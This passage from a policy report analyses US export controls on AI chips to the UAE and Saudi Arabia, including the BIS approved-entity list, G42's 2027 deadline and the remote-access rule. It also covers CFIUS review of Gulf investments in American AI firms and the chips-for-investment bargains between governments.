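| On the list | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | Limits |
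|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

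The entry for the American companies covers their subsidiaries, while the entry for G42 names only one, its cloud computing business Core42. Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, is not on the list. This should not matter as long as Khazna supplies the building and OpenAI, Oracle or G42 receives and uses the chips. If Khazna bought chips for itself, the seller would need a licence.

Anthropic is also missing, though Emirati money helped finance it. It could still rent computing in the UAE from Amazon or Google, but it would need approval to receive chips there in its own name.

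Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, must decide within 30 days, and BIS notifies the applicant within five more days. The procedure does not name the departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review licences, so fewer departments are involved in the decision. A single approval can replace an unlimited number of later licences.

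### The April 2027 deadline and the promise to MGX

G42 and Core42 received their approval for only 270 days. BIS explained in the introduction to the rule that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep it. (Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the date as 10 April, but the regulation has 6 April.)

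Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define "US company". G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware within days without changing its ownership, or it could sell most of its shares to Americans, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised. BIS could accept either change as making G42 a US company.

The binding text, in the note under the list, ends the approval on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention becoming American. If BIS issued no notice, G42 would therefore lose its place even if G42 had become American by then. BIS could also extend the approval while G42 remained Emirati. The deadline gives the US government a reason to reopen the question and some power over the answer, but it does not specify what G42 must do.

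If the approval lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it had already received. New shipments would need licences again, and transfers of existing chips to others in the UAE might too. The American companies on the list would lose nothing, so OpenAI and Oracle could keep equipping their part of Stargate UAE, provided G42 was not a consignee or end user of the chips. G42 also has an obvious reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April.

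MGX got less than G42. BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers sent to the UAE. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that MGX is not on the list. The promise appears only in the introduction, sellers must still apply for each transaction, and BIS can still attach conditions. This may make little difference to an investment firm that mostly buys shares and buildings, but it would matter if MGX also started to own the servers in its data centres.

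### Whether the UAE now has unrestricted access

Commentators disagreed about how far BIS had relaxed its controls. Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, and argued that companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips. Several law firms instead emphasised the rule's limits. Morgan Lewis wrote that it "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE", and Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* said BIS had kept the earlier licence requirement.

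Both descriptions fit the text because they concern different buyers. The law firms are right that a seller still needs a licence to supply an Emirati bank, a university outside the government, Mubadala or MGX. For G42, the rule sets no maximum number of chips, requires no approval of individual sales, and attaches no security or reporting conditions like those in the November 2025 licence. "Near-unfettered" is a fair description of G42's treatment, at least until April 2027.

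The buyers on the list have the largest plans. They include Microsoft and the main companies behind Stargate UAE, which are G42, OpenAI and Oracle. BIS still requires licences for most companies in the UAE, but the rule probably exempts most of the chips. BIS estimates that the rule would mean about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but one application can cover 35,000 chips.

Just Security overstates the list's scope in two ways. It refers to "state-backed Emirati companies like G42", but the list contains only G42 and Core42, and BIS expressly excluded state-owned companies from the approval for government agencies. The article also mentions data centres that these companies could build abroad, but the list covers only chips sent to or within the UAE, so it gives G42 no new rights elsewhere.

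*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and that the company argued the change would strengthen AI security. The rule gives little support for the claim about security. BIS considers a company's compliance record when the company applies to join the list, which is an incentive to behave well, and G42 may have made private commitments. But the rule removed the licences that had carried enforceable conditions and added no equivalent conditions.

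Egan and colleagues at the law firm Skadden described the rule more moderately, as a "meaningful liberalization". This seems the best short description of the rule as a whole, though it understates the change for G42.

The remaining controls rest on different legal bases. BIS rewrote the regulation to name the UAE for the weaker 3A090.b chips, but not for the stronger 3A090.a chips. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS kept the licence requirement for the stronger chips through comments in the rule's introduction. Those comments relied on the worldwide requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which was still in the regulations although BIS had stopped enforcing most of it.

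In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. Its new regulation restored the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The UAE is no longer in any of those groups. However, BIS described the five additions as adding to the "current license requirements", and it seems unlikely to have meant to exempt every unlisted Emirati buyer, so the requirement probably still applies to the UAE. Sellers of powerful chips to unlisted companies there would still want to check how the amended paragraph treats the country.

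### Renting chips from a distance

The most serious objection to the July rule concerned Chinese companies that rent computing in the Gulf. For years BIS did not treat such rental as an export, so a data centre could lawfully rent chips to customers who were barred from buying them. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

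BIS had two ways to limit this. It could restrict remote users through licence conditions. It had also warned in May 2025 that a company might need a licence if it knew that its chips would train an AI model for a Chinese customer and that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Covington advised exporters to check for such uses before shipping. But the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training, and a cloud company may not know what its customer will do with a finished model.

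Once G42 could buy chips without a licence, BIS could no longer use licence conditions to restrict remote users of those chips. Just Security identified this gap in July, and it existed for four months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule refers to "SI" chips because US officials now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sellers need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is. It is in Part 744 of the regulations, which the July rule explicitly left in force, so being on the approved-entity list does not exempt G42, Microsoft or any other listed company.

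According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for the remote-access rule is 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or a few hundred GB300s. The rule would therefore apply before G42 had rented out 1% of the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025. Data centres that are linked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer across them.

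The duty also continues after delivery. If Core42 imported chips for Emirati customers and a year later rented 5,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it would then need a licence, even though the original shipment was lawful without one. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case.

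The rule still depends on what the seller or operator knows, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary that hides who owns it. BIS tells data centres to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but an operator that profits from a customer has little reason to look hard. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. A company could rent chips for that purpose and use them at night to train a language model, and the operator might not notice.

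The November rule also does not bring back the other licence conditions. It requires no regular reports to BIS on G42's chips and gives G42 no new duty to protect the weights of American models on its servers. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of closed model weights, but BIS removed that control in November along with the rest. An American developer that puts a leading model in Abu Dhabi therefore relies mainly on its own security and contracts to protect it.

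BIS added a warning to governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The UAE has more to lose than most countries because it has only just gained its higher status.

The rule's origin is also a little unusual. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. That may reflect the disagreements within the administration that had earlier delayed Gulf licences. The rule is in force, but some details are not final, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

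### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4 and has no approved-entity list, and BIS had announced no Saudi version of the July rule by early December 2026. Humain's permission for 35,000 chips is the largest Saudi approval Commerce has announced. The November regulation restored the formal licence requirement for D:4 countries, so if anything it strengthened the legal basis for the Saudi requirement.

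The difference also affects American companies. Amazon can send any number of chips to its own subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but chips for its planned facility in Riyadh need one. So do the chips for xAI's 500 megawatts with Humain, about 175,000 at the ratio used above. When BIS added Brazil and four Asian countries to the licence requirement in November, it exempted companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting, but it did not extend that exemption to Saudi Arabia.

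Humain therefore has two obstacles that reinforce each other. Lenders and outside shareholders want to see customers, who in turn want to know that the chips will arrive. At the same ratio, Humain would need roughly a million chips to meet its 2030 target, but it has permission to buy only 35,000.

This difference may not last. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states, and Just Security predicted that Saudi Arabia and Israel would ask for the same treatment. BIS could grant it quickly because export control rules are exempt from the usual US requirements for advance notice and public comment. That exemption allowed the UAE rule to take effect the day it was announced. A later administration could tighten the rules again just as quickly. An investor planning a campus over ten years cannot count on either outcome, and that uncertainty mildly discourages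 building.

### Money that buys no chips for the Gulf

An export licence is needed only when something leaves the United States or moves between foreign buyers. When MGX buys shares in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on computing in Texas, nobody exports a chip. BIS therefore has no authority over the share purchase, even if MGX has broken an export rule elsewhere. Chips in Aligned's American data centres also need no licence, even though MGX and its partners own the buildings.

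For data centres in other countries, the need for a licence depends on the location. France is in group A:5 without the special limits that apply to the UAE, so MGX's planned campuses there can generally receive chips without a licence. Aligned also has sites in Brazil, where the November rule now requires a licence, but shipments to American tenants are exempt if the exporter reports them. In both cases, BIS considers the chips' destination and user, and Emirati ownership of the building is not a reason to refuse.

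Refusing licences would not necessarily slow AI as a whole either. As long as Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, a chip that BIS keeps out of Abu Dhabi will probably go to a data centre in the United States or Europe, where Gulf investors can still put their money. If BIS had refused G42 all its chips, MGX would have had more reason to invest in Aligned or Anthropic, which it can do without an export licence.

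## Security review of foreign investment in American AI companies

Foreign investors need no export licence to buy shares in American companies, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, examines such deals for risks to national security. It can set conditions on a deal, and the president can block the purchase or make the investor sell. This makes CFIUS the most direct American lever on Gulf shareholdings, although many small stakes fall outside its power.

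### Who sits on CFIUS and how a review runs

The Treasury chairs the committee. The other permanent members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the White House science office, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. A review runs in up to four steps:

1. The buyer and the American company send in either a short declaration or a full notice. In most cases they may choose whether to file at all.
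2. If they sent a declaration, CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, or tell them that it cannot decide on so little information.
3. If they sent a full notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a review and can add an investigation of up to 45 more. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless the committee finds that it will not harm national security.
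4. CFIUS clears the deal, clears it with conditions, or refers it to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

Companies often file with CFIUS voluntarily because clearance protects them. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that CFIUS will not normally reopen a deal it has cleared, but can call in an unfiled deal at any time. The committee also searches for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it found thousands of possible cases, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine.

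CFIUS can impose conditions that largely separate an investor from the company it partly owns. It can deny the investor access to certain technology, limit its communication with the company, or require a government-approved security officer. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year.

Presidents decided only nine of the 2,263 cases that companies filed with CFIUS from 2016 to 2025. This count understates the committee's influence, because investors usually give up before a case reaches the president. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions the companies would not accept. CFIUS cleared another 15 notices with conditions.

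### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. The investor's rights matter more than its share of the votes. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can also end the company's major contracts. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not, if its only other rights are standard protections for small shareholders.

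CFIUS considers whether foreign shareholders are arms of the same state, so it could assess MGX, Mubadala and G42's holdings in the same company together.

The committee can also review some stakes that give no control. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a copy of the regulation on a legal website, requires at least one of three rights:

- access to important technical information that is not public
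- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate a director
- a say, beyond voting shares, in significant decisions about sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data

Such a stake can be any size, but the company must make critical technology (mostly goods and know-how under export control), own or serve certain infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data on Americans. The data test generally requires records on more than a million people, in categories such as health, finances and location, according to the 2020 text on GovInfo, the government's document archive.

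A developer with a popular chatbot probably meets the data test, because users tell the chatbot about their illnesses and debts. The developer would also count as a technology company if it designed its own advanced AI chips. It is less clear whether its models are critical technology. BIS has dropped its general control on closed model weights, but the Commerce Department required a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

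Aligned was an operating American data centre business when MGX and its partners bought it, so CFIUS could review the purchase if MGX obtained a share of control. CFIUS has less power to review a new data centre that a foreign investor builds itself. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, an unofficial copy of several CFIUS regulations, gives the example of a foreign company that builds its own plant and hires its own staff. That company has not acquired an American business, so CFIUS can review the project only under separate rules for land, which mainly concern sites near military bases, ports and airports.

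The committee also cannot review an ordinary loan unless it gives the lender rights like a shareholder's or the borrower is close to default. A Gulf fund that expected difficulty getting clearance to buy an American data-centre company could therefore lend to that company instead, or build a competitor.

### When investors must file

The parties to an investment must file if it meets either of two tests, both of which apply only to sensitive companies. The first, on state ownership, is met under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* if a foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor and the investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in the American company.

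If a general partner or similar manager runs the investor, as is usual for an investment fund, only the state's share of that manager counts. The outside money in MGX's first fund would therefore make no difference if Abu Dhabi's state-owned companies held 49% or more of the fund's manager.

CFIUS can waive this requirement for an investor that has cooperated with it in the past and can show that no foreign government directs its investments. It granted no waivers in 2025. MGX would have trouble qualifying, since its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

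The second test concerns technology and has no minimum percentage. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when an investor would gain control, or one of the three listed rights, in a company whose critical technology would need US permission to be exported to that investor. Under either test, the parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

### A 3% stake with and without access

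Suppose MGX buys 3% of an American AI developer and receives only ordinary shares. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, the stake would be worth more than $50 billion. MGX could not control the developer and would have none of the three listed rights, so CFIUS would have no power to review the purchase, whatever the price.

Because a security official chairs MGX, CFIUS might decide that the fund has a strategic purpose. MGX could then not use the exemption from the control test for stakes of up to 10%, which applies only if the investor's sole purpose is passive investment. But CFIUS would still have to show that MGX could control the developer or had one of the listed rights, and an ordinary 3% shareholder has neither.

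If the developer also gave MGX regular briefings on unreleased models and a board observer, who can usually speak at meetings but not vote, either right would be enough to let CFIUS review the deal. The regulations include a nearly identical example of a 4% stake with an observer. The briefings count because they are technical. The law excludes information about financial performance, so regular reports on revenue and costs would not count.

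| Question | 3%, shares only | 3%, with observer and technical briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Could MGX control the developer? | No | No |
| Does it gain a listed right? | No | Yes, two |
| Can CFIUS review the deal? | No | Yes |
| Must the parties file because MGX is state-owned? | No | No, because 3% is below 25% |
| Must they file because of the technology? | No | Yes, if sending the developer's critical technology to MGX would need US permission |

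Whether the parties must file with CFIUS depends on the developer's business. If it designs advanced AI chips, sending the designs to MGX would probably need a licence, so the parties would have to file. If the developer is sensitive only because of its users' data, they could choose not to file and accept the risk that CFIUS reviews the deal later.

The rules also apply to changes to an investor's rights after the purchase. If MGX began with ordinary shares and the developer offered it an observer seat two years later, CFIUS could review that change even though MGX had bought nothing new. But once CFIUS has cleared a small stake with an observer seat, the investor can buy more shares without another review as long as it gains no new rights and no control. MGX has bought OpenAI shares about six times, so a single clearance at the start of such a series could cover years of later purchases.

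### What the July 2026 export rule changes

A change in export rules can alter who has to file with CFIUS, because the technology test depends on export permission. The Treasury adopted this test in 2020 in place of one based on lists of industries, according to the amendment on GovInfo.

Only three licence exceptions count under the test, and Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is one of them. If an investor qualifies to receive all of a company's critical technology under these exceptions, the parties need not file on technology grounds.

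The July rule seems to have little effect on filing for Emirati investors. Morgan Lewis reads the benefit as limited to the Emirati government itself, since G42 and Core42 cannot use STA. Mubadala and MGX, which buy shares in American AI companies, gain nothing either. Ministries and the armed forces seldom buy such shares.

Even the Emirati government would have to file if it bought 25% or more of a sensitive company, because the exception applies only to the technology test. CFIUS keeps its power to review any deal that meets the definitions, whether or not a filing is required. The rule would matter more if BIS later approved MGX or G42 for STA. Their lawyers could then advise them that a small stake with a board observer no longer required a filing.

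### What is public about the real stakes

The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including whether anyone has filed. Its annual report gives totals by country and industry but does not name companies, so readers cannot tell from it whether MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI were among the cases. The parties may disclose their own filings, and some do when clearance is good news for their other investors.

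MGX's stakes, on their published terms, resemble the first version of the hypothetical stake, with a small percentage and no known board seat. If the private contracts give MGX no further rights, the purchases needed no filing. PIF and Humain could take fewer extra rights without filing because their stakes are now in SpaceX, whose rockets are under strict export control. A board observer seat there would almost certainly require them to file. The purchase of Aligned is the most likely of MGX's large investments to have gone before CFIUS, since the buyers took over a whole company and would not have wanted to risk a forced sale later.

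| Investor's home | Notices, 2025 | Declarations, 2025 | Notices, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 18 | 6 | 61 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Qatar | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| China | 33 | 5 | 92 |
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 62 |
| All countries | 207 | 140 | 649 |

Investors from the UAE, a country of about 10 million people, filed almost as many notices over the three years as Japan's. This does not show that CFIUS distrusted them, because frequent investors file often, and those who plan to return have good reason to seek clearance even when they could avoid it. The figures also count a deal again when the parties withdraw and refile it, and they cover every industry. Two-thirds of the Emirati notices concerned finance, information and services, a category that includes software and data centres but also insurance and property. Eight of the UAE's 24 filings in 2025 involved companies with critical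 technology, compared with one of Saudi Arabia's seven.

### Two chip companies: Rain AI and Cerebras

The two best-known Gulf cases in AI concern companies that design chips. In 2023 Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, had to give up a stake it had already bought in Rain AI, a start-up that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed. Martin (2026), in *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*, uses the episode to illustrate what Gulf funds dislike about the review process.

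Prosperity7 seems to have left without a formal order. CFIUS lists no presidential decision on any notice filed from 2021 to 2023, and only the president can order a sale against the investor's will. Prosperity7 most likely agreed to sell once it understood that CFIUS would otherwise refer the case to the president. Its stake probably carried control or at least one of the listed rights, because CFIUS could not otherwise have pressed it to leave.

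Cerebras, which competes with Nvidia, had a longer review and a different result. G42, a Cerebras shareholder and by far its largest customer, wanted to buy more shares, and the two companies notified CFIUS. Before it published its IPO plans in September 2024, Cerebras changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the CFIUS notice.

In October 2024 Reuters reported that Cerebras would probably postpone its listing because of the CFIUS review. Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment on 31 March 2025, almost six months later. Reviews can last longer than the 90-day limit because companies may withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the period. Companies did this with 51 of the 207 notices filed in 2025.

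Removing the votes addressed only part of the possible risk. A shareholder without votes can still receive technical information, and a customer that provides most of a company's income can influence it without owning any shares. CFIUS has not published its reasons for clearing the deal, so it is unclear how much the new terms affected its decision.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* argues that CFIUS approved the stake despite concern about G42's relationship with China. It presents the approval as one of ten decisions that favoured the UAE after Emirati investors had put money into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The document is partisan, and the order of events does not show that the investment influenced CFIUS. Before the review ended, G42 had also promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, which gave CFIUS a more ordinary reason to approve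 the stake. Outsiders cannot settle the argument while CFIUS's reasoning is secret.

The two cases differ in the companies, the terms and the administration in office, so they do not show that CFIUS treats Saudi investors more harshly than Emirati ones.

### The Known Investor Program

Gulf funds complain that reviews take too long and that they cannot tell how CFIUS reaches its decisions. Martin reports that Yasir Al Rumayyan, who runs PIF, has said the fund could invest much more in the United States if the restrictions were lifted.

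The Treasury is testing the Known Investor Program, a fast track for investors who file often. It announced the pilot in May 2025, with a small number of participants whose names are confidential, and in February 2026 asked for public comments on a permanent version. Chris Pilkerton, a Treasury official, told The National in September 2026 that the pilot was still under way and that the full programme should start early in 2027.

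The investor would provide detailed information about itself before it has a deal to review. According to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026), Treasury's proposal would require at least three filings in the past three years, including one that CFIUS either cleared or left undecided without asking for more. The investor would also have to expect to file again within a year, describe its owners, managers, decision-making and investment plans, and show "verifiable distance" from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

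Supporters argue that this saves CFIUS from investigating the same buyer repeatedly. Pilkerton said that if the committee already knew who was buying, it could concentrate on the terms of the transaction. That is reasonable, because a fund's ownership changes little between two deals a few months apart, and staff who do not have to study it twice have more time to examine the American company.

It is unclear how much time investors would save. CFIUS cleared 67% of the deals in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when a lack of government funding paused reviews. Reviews that ended at the first stage took 45 days on average and those that went to investigation took 83, so avoiding an investigation would save about five weeks. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 alone delayed reviews by about six weeks. HSF Kramer adds that CFIUS would still have to assess the American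 company and any other foreign investors in the deal. Pilkerton said that the programme would not formally change the timetable.

Critics fear that faster reviews will be weaker. The Senate Democrats note that the UAE had lobbied for quicker approval, and they list the pilot among the decisions that favoured the country. The published proposal only partly supports this fear. It would not guarantee approval or excuse anyone from filing, and it calls for more information than an ordinary case. If CFIUS used all of that information, scrutiny of regular investors could become stricter.

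The greater risk is in how officials would use an investor's file. An investor's connections can change after it joins, and as of February 2026 the Treasury had not decided how often participants must update their information. Officials might also review a new deal less carefully because they trust the buyer, although a familiar investor can make an unusually sensitive purchase.

The rules on China also leave room for judgement. An investor would have to disclose holdings of 10% or more in Chinese companies but could keep them. Mubadala, whose chief executive is also Abu Dhabi's special envoy to China, could probably meet the formal conditions if it has filed often enough. G42 might find it harder, because participants must not knowingly use equipment from companies on the US Entity List, which includes Huawei, a former G42 supplier.

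### Why CFIUS cannot set the pace of AI spending

CFIUS may consider only national security, and it may act only on a risk that arises from the deal under review. The committee might believe that a developer's next model would be dangerous. But if the developer could build the same model with money from an American pension fund, the danger would not come from MGX's investment, and the committee would have no lawful reason to block the deal. It would have a lawful reason if MGX could use its stake to learn how the model worked or to pass the technology to someone else.

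The strongest argument for a broader reading comes from an executive order of September 2022, which directs CFIUS to consider investment trends across an industry as well as single deals. The committee could ask what MGX might learn from stakes in three rival developers, even if each stake looked harmless. But it would be looking for a security risk in the pattern, and the order does not let it limit how much money an industry receives. The law also directs CFIUS to consider American technological leadership, which could favour letting an American developer raise more money.

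Blocking a deal would often have little effect on spending. MGX probably promised less than 2% of the money that OpenAI raised in March 2026, and OpenAI could have looked for another investor. If MGX had to sell its Anthropic shares on the stock market, the buyers would pay MGX, and Anthropic would lose no money. A veto on the purchase of Aligned would have left its data centres running under their existing owners, though it might have slowed their expansion.

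CFIUS also has no power over the campuses in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, because a Gulf company that builds at home is not buying an American business. For investment in the United States, CFIUS describes its mission as protecting national security while preserving the country's position as "the world's premier destination for foreign capital".

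## Bargains between governments: chips, investment pledges and ownership

Gulf governments know Washington wants their capital, and they have used it to bargain for chips. Since 2023 the two sides have traded access to American technology for promises about Chinese suppliers, investment and ownership. A single bargain can cover both a campus in Abu Dhabi and a data centre in Texas, which neither an export licence nor a CFIUS review can do. But the full texts are mostly secret, so it is often hard to tell what each side owes and whether it has delivered.

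### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

In 2023 American officials wanted G42 to give up Chinese technology because they feared China could use it to access American systems. Late that year G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

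The reward came from a company, Microsoft, which bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft said it had consulted both governments closely, according to AP's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*. The deal came with a binding agreement on security standards, which Microsoft called the first of its kind. The agreement's terms do not appear to be public.

Some of G42's promises were easy to check. An inspector can see whether a data centre contains Huawei equipment, and Microsoft's president could ask questions as a G42 director. The sale of the Chinese investments is harder to judge because G42's China fund stayed in Emirati hands. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took on the fund in July 2024, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Senate Banking Democrats.

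Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to win chip licences for the UAE under President Biden, largely because of its work on security. It had spent more than $7.3 billion in the country by the end of 2025, including its G42 stake, and planned to spend another $7.9 billion by 2030, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

G42's promise has looked more necessary since October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had given Huawei technology that China's military used to improve its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that these missiles reportedly outrange some American ones. US intelligence agencies learned of the transfer in 2022, according to Middle East Eye, so even if the report is accurate, it does not show that G42 broke the promise it made a year later.

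This was probably the best-designed of the bargains from the American side, because the demands were specific and G42 had to act on them before it could buy large numbers of chips.

### The 2025 framework: chips for investment

The next bargain was much larger and vaguer. Sheikh Tahnoon dined at the White House in March 2025, and three days later the White House announced that the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Reuters' *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* (2025) noted that the White House had not explained how the investments would reach that sum.

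The American half of the bargain followed in May, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The official summary, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, supports the 5-gigawatt campus, promises to make Emirati investment in the United States more efficient, and sets up a working group. It is four paragraphs long and mentions no number of chips or sum of money.

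The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report from October 2025. An earlier plan had allowed about 100,000 a year in total. These figures come from unnamed officials. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips.

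Senate Banking Democrats describe the plan as lasting five years, which would mean 2.5 million chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, put the need at roughly 500,000 chips a gigawatt, so five years of deliveries would fill the campus exactly. (At the ratio used earlier, they would fill about 7 gigawatts.)

In return the UAE promised reciprocal investment, meaning that a country invests in the United States in exchange for chips. There are two versions of this promise:

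- The UAE will invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).
- The UAE will match the value of the chips it receives dollar for dollar, according to the Bloomberg report.

The two could differ a lot in cost. If each chip, with its share of the server, costs $50,000, matching 2.5 million chips would take $125 billion, or 9% of the $1.4 trillion. Building 5 gigawatts in America at $40 billion a gigawatt would take $200 billion. Most of the $1.4 trillion would then go to something other than matching chips.

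The first version also has a loophole. Aligned, which MGX partly owns, already had more than 5 gigawatts of capacity running or planned, although some of that is in Latin America. If buying a share of an existing company counts as investing in data centres "as large" as those in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could meet most of its obligation without adding any data centres.

If the UAE builds, the bargain speeds up AI. Each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would bring another in the United States, so a full campus would mean 10 gigawatts in total. A government that wanted to slow AI spending could not use this term as it stands.

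### How Washington held back the chips

The Commerce Department used the licences to press for investment. For months after the May announcement, it approved no Nvidia chips for the UAE. Middle East Eye, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials feared China might gain access to the technology and were unsure whether to allow direct sales to a company run by Sheikh Tahnoon.

In October 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of several billion dollars' worth of chips to the UAE, none of them for G42. A US official told Bloomberg that the department did so only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States, but declined to give either figure. Further licences would depend partly on how those plans developed. In November the department approved chips for G42, amounting to about a third of the company's planned yearly share.

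This is the clearest case of an American lever changing a Gulf investor's actions, or at least its plans. The officials had something Abu Dhabi wanted soon, could release it in small amounts, and asked for the investment plan first. Outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE carried out the plan, because neither government has said what was in it.

The security terms are no easier to check. The White House said the UAE would align its national security rules with American ones and protect the chips from diversion. The framework's working group later met in Washington and discussed a security framework that G42 had developed, according to the Emirati promotional site UAE Preferred. G42 therefore helped write the standard by which others will judge it, though it may well know how to secure its own servers.

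### Saudi Arabia's pledge

Saudi Arabia made a similar offer in May 2025, when it committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The crown prince raised this to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington that November, and the two governments signed a partnership on AI. A day later the Commerce Department announced its chip approvals for Humain and G42.

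It is hard to see where the money would come from. PIF has been pulling back from foreign markets, and its reduced target for investment in all foreign countries combined is about $180 billion, less than a third of even the original $600 billion.

Private Saudi companies and other state bodies could add to the total, and the first deals included defence and energy. If arms purchases count, part of the pledge is purchases rather than investment. Riyadh has probably lost little by promising too much, since the Commerce Department has not publicly tied Humain's chips to any particular Saudi investment.

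### How much of the Emirati money can be traced

The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge comes to $140 billion a year. Mubadala invested about $39 billion worldwide in 2025. In spring 2026, the five biggest-spending Gulf funds, including the Saudi and Qatari ones, were together investing at an annual rate of about $104 billion. The UAE would therefore have to invest more in one country than all five funds were investing worldwide.

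By early December 2026, about 17% of the ten years had passed, so an even pace would have brought investment to around $240 billion. The Emirati investments of known size total much less.

| Investment in the United States | Size | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned Data Centers | $40 billion, plus $5 billion for expansion | Bought; the price includes debt and partners' money |
| Data-centre venture by ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company | $25 billion | Announced |
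| Aluminium smelter in Oklahoma | $4 billion | Announced |
| OpenAI shares, March 2026 | Probably $1 billion to $2 billion | Committed |
| Crusoe, an American data-centre company | $1.4 billion | Mubadala invested alongside others |

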